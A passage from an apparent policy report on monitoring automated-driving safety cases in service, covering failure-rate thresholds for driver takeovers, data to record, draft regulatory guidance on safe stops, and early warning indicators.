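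For those links to work, the maker should decide before launch what results would count against the safety case. Suppose the case assumes that 1% of takeovers fail and that handover is no longer acceptable at 2%. The maker could agree to reopen the case if 17 or more of the first 1,000 requests fail. This would happen about 3% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and about 78% of the time if it is 2%. After 5,000 requests, a threshold of 75 failures would catch a 2% rate more than 99% of the time and almost never give a false alarm. A large fleet would reach 5,000 requests in weeks, but a trial before launch is unlikely to reach that many.

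The failure rate is only one of the assumptions that the data can test.

| Assumption in the safety case | What the maker should record | What should trigger a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Few takeovers fail | The outcome of every request, including how the driver steered and braked | More failures than the agreed threshold |
| The car requests help in time | Occasions when the car left its domain or the driver intervened without a request | Any case of a kind that the hazard analysis did not include |
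| The automatic stop reaches a good place | Where each stop ended, and what happened before the vehicle moved | More stops in live lanes than the case assumed |
| The trial participants resembled the customers | How long since the driver's last takeover, and what they were doing | Common conditions that the trial left out |

A single event should be enough for the second assumption. Silent departures from the domain are hard to count, because a car that does not detect the boundary would not normally record crossing it. One confirmed case may therefore mean that many others went unnoticed. Such a case also casts doubt on G7.1, on which the rest of the handover depends.

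Data on stops may be harder to get from the official reports. In July 2026, negotiators revised the draft guidance on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the text now covers failures to reach a safe state in the way the safety case describes, but no longer includes provisions on where the system stopped. The negotiators postponed the question of a badly placed stop that contributes to a collision. The first change helps because it makes the safety case a standard for judging the car in service. But it also gives makers a reason to write vague safety cases, since a maker that promised only to stop somewhere would rarely have to report a failure.

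According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International has proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one within the declared operating domain. Weighing frequency and severity is sensible, but a takeover often goes wrong just after the car has left its domain, and a manufacturer could argue that the test excludes these cases. The guidance should make clear that failures during a handover count wherever they happen.

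Crashes are too rare to be the only warning. The European Commission has also presented research on indicators that might reveal danger earlier, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scores are good, but the records come from people driving ordinary cars, so they do not show which measurements predict a failed handover. Late steering corrections and hard braking in the first half-minute after a transfer would be obvious candidates to test.

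When a threshold is crossed, the maker can restrict the system rather than withdraw it or leave it unchanged. It can lower the maximum speed, exclude the roads where takeovers fail, or make the car stop first in conditions where asking the driver to take over has worked badly. Each change also alters the safety case, because a smaller domain has more boundaries for the car to recognise and may lead to more handovers.

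The maker should sometimes also reopen the safety case after the system improves. If a software update cuts takeover requests from one a week to one a year, customers will have less recent practice than the drivers in the trial and the early service data. The maker would then need new evidence for the 1% figure.
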